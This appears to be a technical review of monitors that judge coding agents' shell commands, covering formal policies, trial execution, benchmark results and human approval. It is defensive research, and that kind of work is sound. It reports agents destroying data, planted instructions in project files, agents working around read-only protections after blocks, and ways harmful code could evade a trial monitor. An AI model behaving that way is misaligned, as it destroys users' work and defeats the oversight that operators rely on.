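| ProbGuard | With enough runs, the estimated risk is probably close to the true one | An expert defines the unsafe states | Facts chosen by an expert |
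| VeriGuard | The policy function satisfies its conditions | A model, with answers from the user | A model fills in the function's inputs |
| Progent | Permissions grow only with approval | A model, plus optional fixed rules | A model reads tool results and updates the policy |

None of these guarantees ensures that the policy itself is right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this point about the hand-written policies in an earlier version of Progent. Soteria's researchers could at least compare their formulas with a written airline policy, clause by clause. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) measure how much of such a document a formal translation covers, and their automatic translation covered substantially more than earlier hand-written code. But a user's request to a coding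 agent may omit the crucial rule, leaving nothing to translate.

The monitor also has to read the system's state correctly. For example, VeriGuard's verified function might take an input called `backup_exists`. If the model that supplies the inputs misreads a file listing and enters "true" when there is no backup, the function follows its policy correctly but allows a deletion that permanently loses the data.

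Finally, the tool has to do what its contract says. If a contract had left out the loss of PocketOS's backups, every proof would have been correct, but the backups would still have been deleted with the storage volume. A shield with a wrong model has the same flaw. Soteria tests the postcondition after each call and aborts if it is false, but this is too late if the call is irreversible.

### From typed tools to the shell

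These systems work best with typed tools, which have a name, a few inputs of known kinds and one documented effect. The shell is a single tool whose only input is text. Writing a contract for it poses the same problem as building a shield's model, because someone would have to describe what every possible command does. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) models an agent as a language model that writes programs for a general-purpose computer, which fairly describes an agent with a shell.

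Soteria's rules for Toolathlon illustrate the difficulty. One formula forbids any terminal command that contains `rm -rf` or one of three similar strings. Another forbids commands that contain both `rm` and a file extension such as `.csv`. As written, it would block `cat format.csv`, which only displays a file, because "format" contains the letters "rm". A database formula requires every `DELETE` query to contain `WHERE`, but a query whose condition matches every row also satisfies it. Dafny can prove that a plan obeys these formulas, but for shell commands this only proves that they do or don't contain certain strings, so it covers no more than a deny list would.

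Progent has the same limitation. Its rules can match a command against a pattern, and the solver can determine exactly whether a new pattern permits more command strings than the old one, but not whether it permits more damage. ProbGuard might carry over to shell commands better because it watches states and so depends less on the text. Someone would still have to choose facts about those states that a program can read reliably, and collect many runs in which agents came close to destroying something.

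### Replacing the dangerous parts of the shell

An alternative is to give the agent typed operations in place of commands. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, describe a system of this kind that their company, OpenKedge, built for cloud services. To remove a server, the agent submits a request with the action `TERMINATE_NODE`, a target and a reason. A separate program checks the request against the policy and the actual state of the cloud, and only that program holds the passwords needed to carry it out. If the agent's reason is that the server is overloaded but measurements show a load of 15%, the program rejects the request.

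In a simulation, the system blocked all 2,500 unsafe requests and executed all 7,500 harmless ones, with a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds. The developers assembled the requests themselves, which makes the result less impressive. Their guarantee also assumes that every change goes through the checking program and that the program has all the information it needs.

The first assumption fails if the agent also has an ordinary shell and can find a credential. PocketOS's agent found an access token on the user's disk, so a safer deletion tool alongside the shell would not have helped unless someone had also removed or restricted that token. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports a simpler case, in which blocking the agent's file-deletion tool achieved little while the shell could still delete files.

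The Zup team considers the shell indispensable for running tests, build tools and Git, and *Flowsh* (2026) adds everyday jobs such as searching files and converting PDFs. Without a shell, each of these would need its own typed tool, which nobody is likely to write and maintain. *Flowsh* therefore keeps the shell and attaches lasting labels to files to record how confidential and trustworthy they are. Because network requests can't be undone once they are sent, it holds back forbidden ones so that the agent can ask for approval.

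Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, suggest a compromise in which agents write small programs in Scala, a programming language that can track which files, services and other resources each piece of code may use. Before a program runs, the language checks it and rejects it if it tries to use anything else. Agents can therefore combine operations freely without a free-form shell, and they did so with no significant loss in task performance. But if such a program starts an ordinary command-line tool, someone presumably has to vouch for what that tool does.

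For most teams, restricting only part of what the shell can do is probably the practical choice. Local work such as building and testing can stay in the shell, where copies of the files limit the damage. Deleting databases, cloud resources and backups should go through typed operations, and the shell should have no passwords that permit the same changes. Grigorev's agent could then still have proposed `terraform destroy`, but the command could not have deleted the production database. The typed operations are few enough that someone can write careful contracts for them.

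### Is a partial guarantee worth having?

Even if formal policies don't catch everything, a good argument for them is that people can inspect the rules and get the same verdict every time for the same action and recorded state. To demonstrate this consistency, He and Yu reconstructed all 7,500 executed actions from their system's log. Claude Code's judge, by contrast, changed some of its verdicts when it reviewed the same actions again.

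Repeatability also makes mistakes easier to fix. If an AgentSpec rule allows a harmful deletion, the operator can find and correct the condition that failed, and the correction applies from then on. With a model judge, changing the prompt may fix one case and break another, as Anthropic found when it tried to reduce its judge's misses. Formal rules also run quickly. AgentSpec evaluates its conditions in about three milliseconds, while the average coding task in its test took 25 seconds.

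An error in a rule recurs every time the rule applies, and the word "verified" may make users trust the rule too much. Both are good reasons to test a policy on real work before relying on it. An operator who logs each call and the state at the time can run a new rule against months of past calls and count the acceptable commands it would have blocked. None of the studies of these systems reports that number for shell commands.

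## Running the command first and judging its effects

Formal policies work poorly for the shell because nobody can describe in advance what every command will do. A monitor can instead run the command somewhere safe and check the result.

In an example from *Shall We Approve?*, a user asks an agent to remove a project's build files and recompile it. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. Make runs whatever commands a project's `Makefile` lists under a name such as `clean`. In one workspace, the `clean` entry deletes `build/`, which the second half of the command recreates. In another, it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and its local history. Because the command is identical, a static rule must block it in both workspaces or allow it in both. The user's request is also identical, so it doesn't help a model distinguish the two cases.

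In trial execution, the monitor runs the command in an isolated, restorable copy of the workspace and decides afterwards whether to keep the result. This avoids the analysis that a precondition monitor would need to do before the command runs. A precondition monitor could read a `Makefile`, but the `Makefile` may start a script that starts a compiled program, and the monitor would have to work out what each of them does.

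### How Caper handles a command

Caper, the monitor in *Shall We Approve?*, keeps each task in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and, in this case, no network access. It handles each proposed command in five steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command there with a time limit and records the requests that every resulting program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a server. The agent doesn't receive the output yet.
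3. It condenses the recording into a short effects report.
4. A language model, the approver, receives the user's task, the session's history, the command and the effects report, and answers "allow" or "block".
5. If the answer is "allow", the container keeps its new state and the agent receives the output. If it is "block", Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

An allowed command runs only once, because the result of the trial becomes the real result. Caper therefore doesn't have the gap between the check and the change that is a problem for precondition monitors.

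The recording of a single command is often tens of kilobytes long and mostly routine. The effects report keeps lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and reads of files that hold passwords or keys. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. It also lists what a program read before it produced output or tried to connect, so the approver can tell whether the program might be leaking a secret. Caper's reports are meant to be about 4 KB and never exceed 8 KB. If Caper has to omit events, it includes a count of them.

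In one test, the agent ran a project script that was supposed to check dependencies. The script also read `.env`, a file of settings and passwords, and tried to contact outside servers. Caper reduced a 165 KB recording to 3.4 KB, and the approver blocked the command because a dependency check needs neither action. The script changed no files, so a monitor that only compared the workspace before and after would have missed both actions.

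The approver is still a model judge, so it can make the same kinds of mistakes as other judges. It also reads shortened tool outputs, which Anthropic withholds from its own judge in case they contain planted instructions. The approver is prompted to treat all of this material as evidence and not to follow any instructions in it.

### Two sets of tasks

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents 716 tasks in which an agent works on a small software project and can do real damage inside a container. In 289 tasks, an attacker has planted instructions in the project's files or in a tool's output. In 186, there is no attacker, but the agent can choose a risky shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the other 241, the request sounds reasonable, but a README file or a setting in the project shows that carrying it out directly would be dangerous.

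Hu and colleagues judged each run by its commands and their effects on the workspace, using fixed checks and a language model. They tested 13 models without a separate monitor. Claude Opus 4.6 caused harm in 54.7% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 84.7%, not counting runs in which the agent failed to do the task or refused without good reason. Harm was most common in tasks with warnings in the workspace, averaging 82.5% of runs.

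The Caper paper uses the 682 SABER tasks that need only a shell and adds a second set, YoloFS-Ext, built from 13 small projects in an earlier study. In each of YoloFS-Ext's 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention. The harmful code is in a script, behind a `Makefile`, at the end of a chain of scripts, or in a compiled program. Each dangerous task has a harmless twin with the same request, command and other files, but no harmful code in the tool.

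The agent used GLM-5.3-Flash throughout. The comparison included CARE, Claude Code's auto mode, three models that classify requests or actions as safe or unsafe, and YoloFS, which shows the agent its changes but blocks nothing. Auto mode and Caper both used GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge.

| Monitor | SABER: harmed | SABER: completed safely | Hidden harm: harmed | Hidden harm: completed safely | Harmless twins blocked |
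|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 44.7% | 94.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 18.6% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 52.1% | 67.6% | 17.6% | 0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
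| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

These are the percentages of tasks that ended in harm, so they aren't miss rates. An agent may avoid the harm by itself, or get past the monitor on a second attempt.

### What the SABER result says about deletions

The Caper paper corrects SABER's checks before using them, because the original checks sometimes counted a command as harmful when the agent had only written it to a file. The correction could have favoured Caper, but Caper still had the lowest rate with the original checks, at 9.0% against 16.0% to 23.4% for the six other systems.

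The overall rate hides the results for data and file destruction, which matter more for irreversible commands. These are two of SABER's eight categories of harm. The published percentages imply the following numbers of harmed tasks. They cover 580 tasks because the researchers left out any task that lacked a final verdict for one of the systems.

| Category | Tasks | No monitor | CARE | Auto mode | Caper |
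|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data destruction | 77 | 21 | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| File-system destruction | 47 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| The other six | 456 | 86 | 69 | 69 | 23 |

In the two destructive categories combined, 16 tasks ended in harm under Caper, 17 under auto mode and 18 under CARE. Almost all of Caper's lead comes from the other categories, such as leaked information and tampering with code. This is probably because SABER's destructive commands mostly name what they destroy, so a monitor can recognise them from the text. The monitor still has to judge whether the user wanted the deletion, and it can't learn that by running the command.

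Caper also lowered the share of SABER tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% to 48.6%. It blocked at least one command in 79% of the tasks. All of SABER's tasks contain a danger, so many of these blocks were surely right, but the test doesn't measure the false-positive rate for ordinary work.

### Harm hidden in the tool

Trial execution greatly reduces harm when the harm comes from code that the command calls. In Claude Code, with the same agent and judge models, replacing auto mode's judge with Caper cut the share of harmed tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%.

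In one task, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`. The command also dropped three tables, and auto mode allowed it. Caper's effects report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command because it would lose data without a backup. The agent then copied the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

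TS-Guard did worse than no monitor. It blocked 39% of the commands but stopped the harmful one in only 9% of the dangerous tasks. It may have prevented agents from inspecting the tool before they ran it.

The set favours a monitor that observes effects because its designers made the dangerous and harmless commands identical. It measures how well monitors handle hidden harm, not how often hidden harm occurs. The 1.0% for the twins is one task in 102, and it counts only blocks of the command that starts the tool. The published totals imply that at least five twins had some command blocked.

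### Why predicting the effects is not enough

Running every command first is unnecessary work if a model can predict the effects by reading the scripts. Caper tested whether a model can do this on YoloFS-Ext by changing what the approver received.

| The approver receives | Tasks harmed | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Command, request and history | 17.6% | 61.8% |
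| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects only | 1.0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Luna made the predictions by reading the command and up to 16 files that the command referred to. Predictions prevented slightly more harm than observation, but the approver still blocked more than half of the harmless twins. It blocked every twin whose tool was a compiled program, which the predicting model couldn't read. The researchers attribute these blocks to the uncertainty left by a prediction. An observation can also clear a harmless command, which is the main advantage of a trial.

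Surprisingly, the last row shows that the approver with the effects report did best when it didn't know what the user had asked for. In this set, the harm never involves a file that the request mentions, so knowing the request can only make the harm seem justified. The result wouldn't carry over to ordinary work, where users do ask agents to delete things and the approver needs to know when they have.

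The quality of the approver also matters. With a weaker model as the approver, the effects report cut the share of blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harmed tasks rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Details in the report matter most for overwritten files. Removing the changed lines from the report raised harmful overwrites from three to ten, while harmful deletions went from five to four. Without those lines, the report still makes a missing file obvious, but it shows an overwrite only as a change in file size.

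### The cost of a trial

The snapshot, recording and clean-up add about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The approver takes a median of 3.2 seconds. Together, they add about 40 seconds to a SABER task of roughly ten commands. Model fees rise from $0.006 per task without a monitor to $0.019. Most of this increase would occur with any judge of this kind, because the same approver costs $0.017 without effects reports.

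These projects were tiny, and larger workspaces could be slower. *DeltaBox* (2026), which compares ways of saving and restoring an agent's environment, gives 50 milliseconds to 10 seconds for taking a Docker snapshot and 1 to 10 seconds for restoring one.

### Letting the agent or the user judge

Caper gives the decision to a separate model before the agent continues, while YoloFS gives it first to the agent and then to the user. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) designed YoloFS after studying 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the reports that mentioned recovery, 40% involved a partial or total loss that nobody could reverse. In 68% of those that mentioned the agent's reaction, the agent had carried on as if nothing were wrong.

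YoloFS is a layer between the agent and the real file system. Every change goes into a holding area, and the original files stay unchanged until the user commits the session. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent a list of changed files. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but only the user can commit. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before a command opens a protected path.

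On 11 tasks with hidden damage, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 noticed and undid the damage in eight and accepted the changes in the other three. One deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, and the agent noticed the deletion but considered it a normal part of deployment. The user could still have rejected all three changes, but a program played the user, so the tests don't measure how often a person would spot a missing folder in a long list of changes.

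In the larger test with YoloFS-Ext, the agent went back to an earlier state in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. Of the 36 tasks where it never went back, 33 ended in harm. The comparison with Caper is somewhat harsh on YoloFS, because the researchers counted harm in the state the user would have received for review. Their version of YoloFS also had no permission prompts, so the 21.2% on SABER probably understates its protection against leaks. Still, the agent is a poor sole judge of a command it has just decided to run.

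YoloFS also interrupts the user less often. On 112 routine file tasks, it averaged 0.4 user interactions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed an earlier system in which actions take effect and a person checks the outcome afterwards. For files and databases, the system can keep the old version in Git or hold a database transaction open until the user accepts the result. It can also have a language model write a second command that reverses the first, and test both commands on a copy of the files or a small imitation of the database. For web services, it records whether a reversal worked and uses that record next time, so that "we allow the LLM to be wrong at most once". Even one failed reversal is too many if the action deletes the only copy of a database. Patil and colleagues don't report how often the model's reversals worked.

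Rollback also needs the right trigger. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a prototype that copies the workspace before a risky command and restores it if the command ends with an error. This protects against a half-finished installation. But a script that successfully deletes the source code ends without an error, so the prototype would keep the deletion and discard the copy. The prototype blocks the best-known destructive commands with a deny list, but the list can miss harmful commands hidden in a script.

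### What a local snapshot leaves out

Caper's snapshots cover the container's files but not the memory of running programs. *DeltaBox* warns that restoring only the files makes them inconsistent with the programs' memory. When Caper blocks a command, it starts a new container from the snapshot. This would stop a local database server, for example, and could lose recent entries that the server hadn't yet written to disk. Docker's snapshots also leave out folders that the container shares with the host machine, so an operator who shares a project folder this way would need another method of restoring it.

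Caper deletes the snapshot as soon as the approver allows the command. Keeping snapshots for a few days seems better, because it would make most wrongly approved deletions inside the container reversible, whether the approver or the user made the mistake. The median snapshot in the tests added only 407 bytes of storage.

A trial also covers only one run. A clean-up script that deletes files older than 30 days may delete nothing in a new project but many files a month later. Caper tests the script again each time the agent runs it, but the script goes untested when a scheduled job or a colleague runs it outside Caper.

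The researchers didn't test attackers who know about Caper. They acknowledge that harmful code could behave differently during a trial, take effect later, or be split across several commands that each look harmless. They also acknowledge that planted text could reach the approver through the effects report. The 7.8% therefore applies to code that does its damage immediately and doesn't try to avoid detection.

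### Deletions on someone else's server

Trial execution works only if the monitor can restore everything the command changes. It can't undo changes on a cloud provider's servers, such as those that held PocketOS's database.

Caper would have run the PocketOS agent's deletion request without network access, so the request wouldn't have reached Railway, the cloud provider. The effects report would have shown a program reading an access token and trying to connect to Railway, which might have been enough for a block. But it couldn't have shown what the request would delete, because the deletion happens on Railway's servers. If the approver had allowed the command, the agent would have received only a connection error. The operator has to open the network to let the agent do legitimate cloud work, and then the deletion happens during the trial, before any verdict. The same applies to `terraform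 destroy`.

One remedy is to hold back the outgoing request. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) runs local changes in a copy and queues external actions until it has checked the whole task. An unprotected agent broke the rules in all 45 risky workflows. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14 before any lasting effect, and Cordon stopped all 45. However, a queued deletion has no effects to observe yet, so the monitor has to judge it from its contents and the steps that led to it.

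As with any monitor that holds actions back, the agent has to continue without their real results. *Atomix* (2026), for example, queues emails and money transfers and tells the agent only that they are queued. It also needs an adapter for each tool to describe what the tool affects, and if the description is too narrow, conflicting actions can get through.

If the remote system can hold back changes itself, the monitor can inspect real effects there too. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, which compares the actual changes with an outcome someone approved beforehand and commits them only if they match. It rejected the mismatches in all 39 combinations of task and fault and let every correct run through. The 12 tasks had exact approved outcomes, which most requests to a coding agent lack.

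Some providers offer a dry run, which checks a request without carrying it out. Patil and colleagues suggest extending dry runs so that the user can preview the resulting state and approve it. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions similarly lets the user find out what a deletion broke while the data still exists.

Running a command first and judging its effects does not work if the command goes to a service that offers no preview, transaction or delay, or if it sends messages or secrets off the machine. A monitor can stop such commands only by judging the request before it goes out. An operator can prevent them more reliably by not giving the agent the credentials.

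## What errors add up to over a working session

The error rates in the earlier sections are for single commands, but an agent can propose hundreds of commands in one session. A monitor's value in daily use also depends on how many of those commands are dangerous, the consequences of each kind of mistake, and what the agent does after a block.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

*CARE* works through an example in which 1% of commands are dangerous, so 10,000 commands include 100 dangerous ones and 9,900 acceptable ones. CARE detects 75.9% of dangerous commands, which means it catches about 76 of the 100 and misses about 24. With a false-positive rate of 0.91%, it also blocks about 90 acceptable commands. The lower row of the table repeats the calculation for the case where 0.1% of commands are dangerous.

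| Share of commands that are dangerous | Caught | Missed | Wrongly blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76 | 24 | 90 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 7.6 | 2.4 | 91 | 7.7% |

At 0.1%, only about one block in 13 is correct, although the monitor is exactly as accurate as before. If π is the share of dangerous commands, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

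share of blocks that are correct = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

If 0.1% of commands are dangerous, a monitor's false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.076%, a twelfth of CARE's, for most of its blocks to be correct.

The true share is uncertain but probably closer to 0.1% than to 1%. OpenAI's judge denied seven (0.07%) of the 10,000 actions in the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues. Some of those denials may have been wrong, and the judge never reviewed the actions that stayed in the sandbox. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) repeats a finding from an Anthropic study of agents' autonomy that 0.8% of actions were irreversible, though users presumably wanted most of those.

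### False blocks in a session of 500 calls

In Anthropic's March test, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of tool calls. If every acceptable call independently carries that risk, the chance of at least one false block in 500 calls is

1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 86.5%

and the average is two.

A monitor's errors are unlikely to be independent, because an agent issues many similar commands while working on one task. A monitor that misclassifies one of them will often misclassify the next. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) reports 64 denials over seven weeks of research work, under rules that barred an agent from some files. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands in one line, and two patterns account for most of those 54.

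In CARE's tests on harmless tasks, Granite Guardian blocked 44% of commands when the agent had one attempt at each of 300 tasks. When the agent had up to five turns, the share rose to about 62%, assuming one command per turn. The extra turns mostly went to tasks where the guard had already blocked a command.

When false blocks cluster, fewer sessions contain one, but some contain many. Suppose 20 sessions of 500 calls each produce 40 false blocks in total. If the errors are independent, about 17 of the sessions contain at least one. If the errors come in groups of ten, at most four sessions do, and the agent may be close to unusable in those four.

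The same reasoning applies to auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row. If false blocks were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, three in a row would occur in about one session in 31,000. A session that reaches the limit therefore probably does so because the judge keeps misreading the task or the agent keeps trying something it shouldn't, rather than by chance.

Misses also accumulate. Auto mode misses 17% of overeager actions, so an agent that attempts four has a 53% chance of getting at least one through, if the errors are independent.

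### How likely must harm be before a block is worthwhile?

Let *p* be the probability that a command is harmful, *L* the loss if it runs and is harmful, and *C* the cost of blocking it if it is acceptable. Allowing the command has an expected cost of *pL*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. The monitor should therefore block when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*)

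This is a standard result, and *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the same threshold for approvals in factories.

Suppose a wrong block wastes two minutes. If the command deletes a folder that someone can restore from Git in ten minutes, blocking saves time on average when the chance that the deletion is unwanted exceeds 2/12, or 17%. If the folder holds 40 hours of work with no copy, the loss is 2,400 minutes and the threshold falls to 2/2,402, or about one in 1,200. These numbers are invented, but the two thresholds would still be far apart if the numbers changed a lot. A monitor that uses one threshold for every command will be too strict about recoverable deletions, too lenient about irreversible ones, or both.

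No current judge can reliably tell a one-in-500 risk from a one-in-5,000 risk. In practice, the low threshold means a monitor should stop an irreversible command unless it has positive evidence that the user wants it.

The monitor should also estimate the probability of harm before it considers the penalty for an error. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), four models reviewing code gave probabilities under equal error penalties and under a penalty of 10. Decisions based on the second set of probabilities were worse for all four models, even with the same threshold. A harness can avoid this by asking the model only how likely harm is and applying the threshold in ordinary code.

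An operator who can't estimate the loss can instead set a limit on false alarms and choose the threshold that catches the most within it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) proposes this for monitors that read a model's internal activity. The limit can differ between groups of tasks. For shell commands, it would make sense to accept far more false alarms on deletions of data with no confirmed copy than on everything else.

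Asking a person is another option, but it also takes time. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Mozilla's software tests, where a failure may be a real fault or a random glitch. Ignoring a real fault wastes two hours, undoing a good change wastes one hour, and asking a person takes 15 minutes either way. Asking therefore loses the least time on average when the probability of a real fault is between 12.5% and 75%. Estimating 30% when the probability is really 50% does no damage, because asking is the best choice in both cases. The calculation assumes that the person answers correctly.

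### What agents do after a block

A false block does little harm only if the agent recovers from it. Anthropic says the agent normally needs a single retry after a false block, because it is told why the command was blocked. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials it received. In one test in *Shall We Approve?*, Caper blocked a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the agent then finished the deployment safely by copying the files itself.

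Agents respond much less well when a refusal looks like a fault. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions, using a model to play the user and invent the tool outputs. When the agent tried to edit a particular file, it received only an error that the file was read-only. Depending on the model, the agent tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions.

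A bare error is ambiguous because the file's permissions might have been wrong. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the test with a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still got around the protection in 13 sessions. The agents had this rule from the start, so the test doesn't measure the effect of an explanation that arrives after a block. But the results fit the earlier database tests, in which naming the failed condition almost ended repeated unsafe writes.

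Unexplained blocks also lower success rates and raise costs. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents under operating-system limits on network access, file writes and administrator rights. The agents saw these limits only as ordinary errors. On the 82 tasks that were still solvable, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents seldom gave up. Early stops rose only from 2.4% to 2.7% of runs, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 blocked operations. Across all 89 tasks, average costs rose by 16% to 167%, depending on the agent.

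The evidence on explicit refusals is better but thinner. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents stopped and reported the refusal in all 15 runs of a test in which a server rejected their requests. In another of its tests, one agent sent seven requests to a gate that denied them. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, watched the agent continue with another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

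Each new attempt gives the monitor another chance to make a mistake. If a judge with a 17% miss rate independently reviews three versions of the same harmful action, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. The real figure is probably lower, because a judge that has flagged an action once will tend to flag it again. Still, the added risk is a good reason to limit retries.

Codex, like auto mode, has such a limit. According to OpenAI, it interrupts the agent's turn after three consecutive denials or ten in the last 50 reviews. The limit of ten catches an agent that alternates between harmless commands and forbidden ones. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found that Claude Code keeps a separate count for each background agent, so a session with several of them can accumulate more blocks before it reaches a limit.

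People also need to know why a command was blocked. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) describes three incidents in which a tool blocked an action the user had clearly authorised and offered no way to proceed. When Codex's desktop app rejected deletions of cache folders, the only explanation it gave was "blocked by policy". Codex's terminal version lets the user approve one retry of a denied action. The judge still reviews that retry, with the user's approval as context, and can refuse it again.

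### How well do people review commands?

Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's March post. This is partly rational, because dangerous prompts are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who answers 50 a day sees a dangerous one about every 20 working days, and approving everything is correct 99.9% of the time.

The August test measured attention more directly. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic told the paid testers that they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They rejected 143 of the 1,053 planted commands (13.6%), while auto mode's judge blocked 937 (89%).

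The gap is far too large to be chance, but it is probably exaggerated because the testers had no work of their own at stake. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers rejected, so the detection rates lack matching false-positive rates. The drop in rejections over long sessions looks like fatigue, though the testers who answered the most prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

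Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 70% of developers who knew of an incident or a worrying practice often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap may exist because heavy users hear about more incidents and also approve more. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving six of seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

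Some failures of user review come from the approval prompts. Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the command. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in current products show just the raw command on one line. A prompt that showed which files a command would delete and whether copies exist would give the user something to check.

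The testers' results change the calculation of when a monitor should ask the user. Suppose a command has a 1% chance of destroying 40 hours of work, a prompt takes one minute, and a wrong block wastes two.

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | 24 minutes |
| Ask someone who catches every harmful command | 1 minute |
| Ask someone who catches 13.6% of them | 22 minutes |
| Block | 2 minutes |

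With these numbers, asking the user is better than blocking only if the user catches about 96% of harmful commands. A monitor should therefore ask rarely enough that people still read the question. But in simulations of tired users, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered.

### Combining two monitors

An operator can run two monitors and block a command if either objects, or only if both do. Let their miss rates be *m*₁ and *m*₂ and their false-positive rates *f*₁ and *f*₂. If their errors are independent and either one can block, the combined rates are

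misses = *m*₁*m*₂ and false positives = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)

If both monitors must flag a command to block it, the formulas swap. The two false positive rates are multiplied together, and a miss by either monitor lets the command through. The table applies this to CARE's rates (24% and 0.91%) and auto mode's (17% and 0.4%). These rates come from different tests, so the results are only illustrative.

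| Rule | Errors | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either objects | Independent | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| Block if either objects | Overlapping as much as possible | 17% | 0.91% |
| Block only if both object | Independent | 37% | 0.004% |
| Block only if both object | Overlapping as much as possible | 24% | 0.4% |

Either monitor should be able to block an irreversible command on its own, because a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. But if the weaker monitor also misses every destructive command that the better one misses, the pair misses as many as the better one would alone.

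In Anthropic's test of human reviewers, the testers missed nearly all the dangerous commands that auto mode missed. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed. This implies that both caught 137 and both missed 110. If the testers had caught the same share of the 116 commands auto mode missed as they did of all the commands, they would have caught about 16 instead of six. Adding the testers to auto mode would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, people would have to answer roughly 175,000 prompts to catch one dangerous command that auto mode missed.

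Running the same judge several times has a similar weakness. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that repeated checks need not reduce errors geometrically when the error rate depends on the item. Suppose a tenth of dangerous commands are difficult, and a judge misses 90% of those and 10% of the rest, for an average of 18%. Two independent runs would both miss 9% of the commands, instead of the 3.2% that the average suggests, and three would all miss 7.4% instead of 0.6%. Almost all the remaining misses are difficult commands, which another run would probably miss too.

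A second monitor helps most if it has information that the first lacks. CARE and auto mode's judge work very differently, but neither observes what a script does when it runs. In Caper's tests with hidden harm, well over half of the tasks ended in harm under each monitor. Combining the two would probably have prevented little of that harm, whereas a trial run would have given either one the missing evidence.
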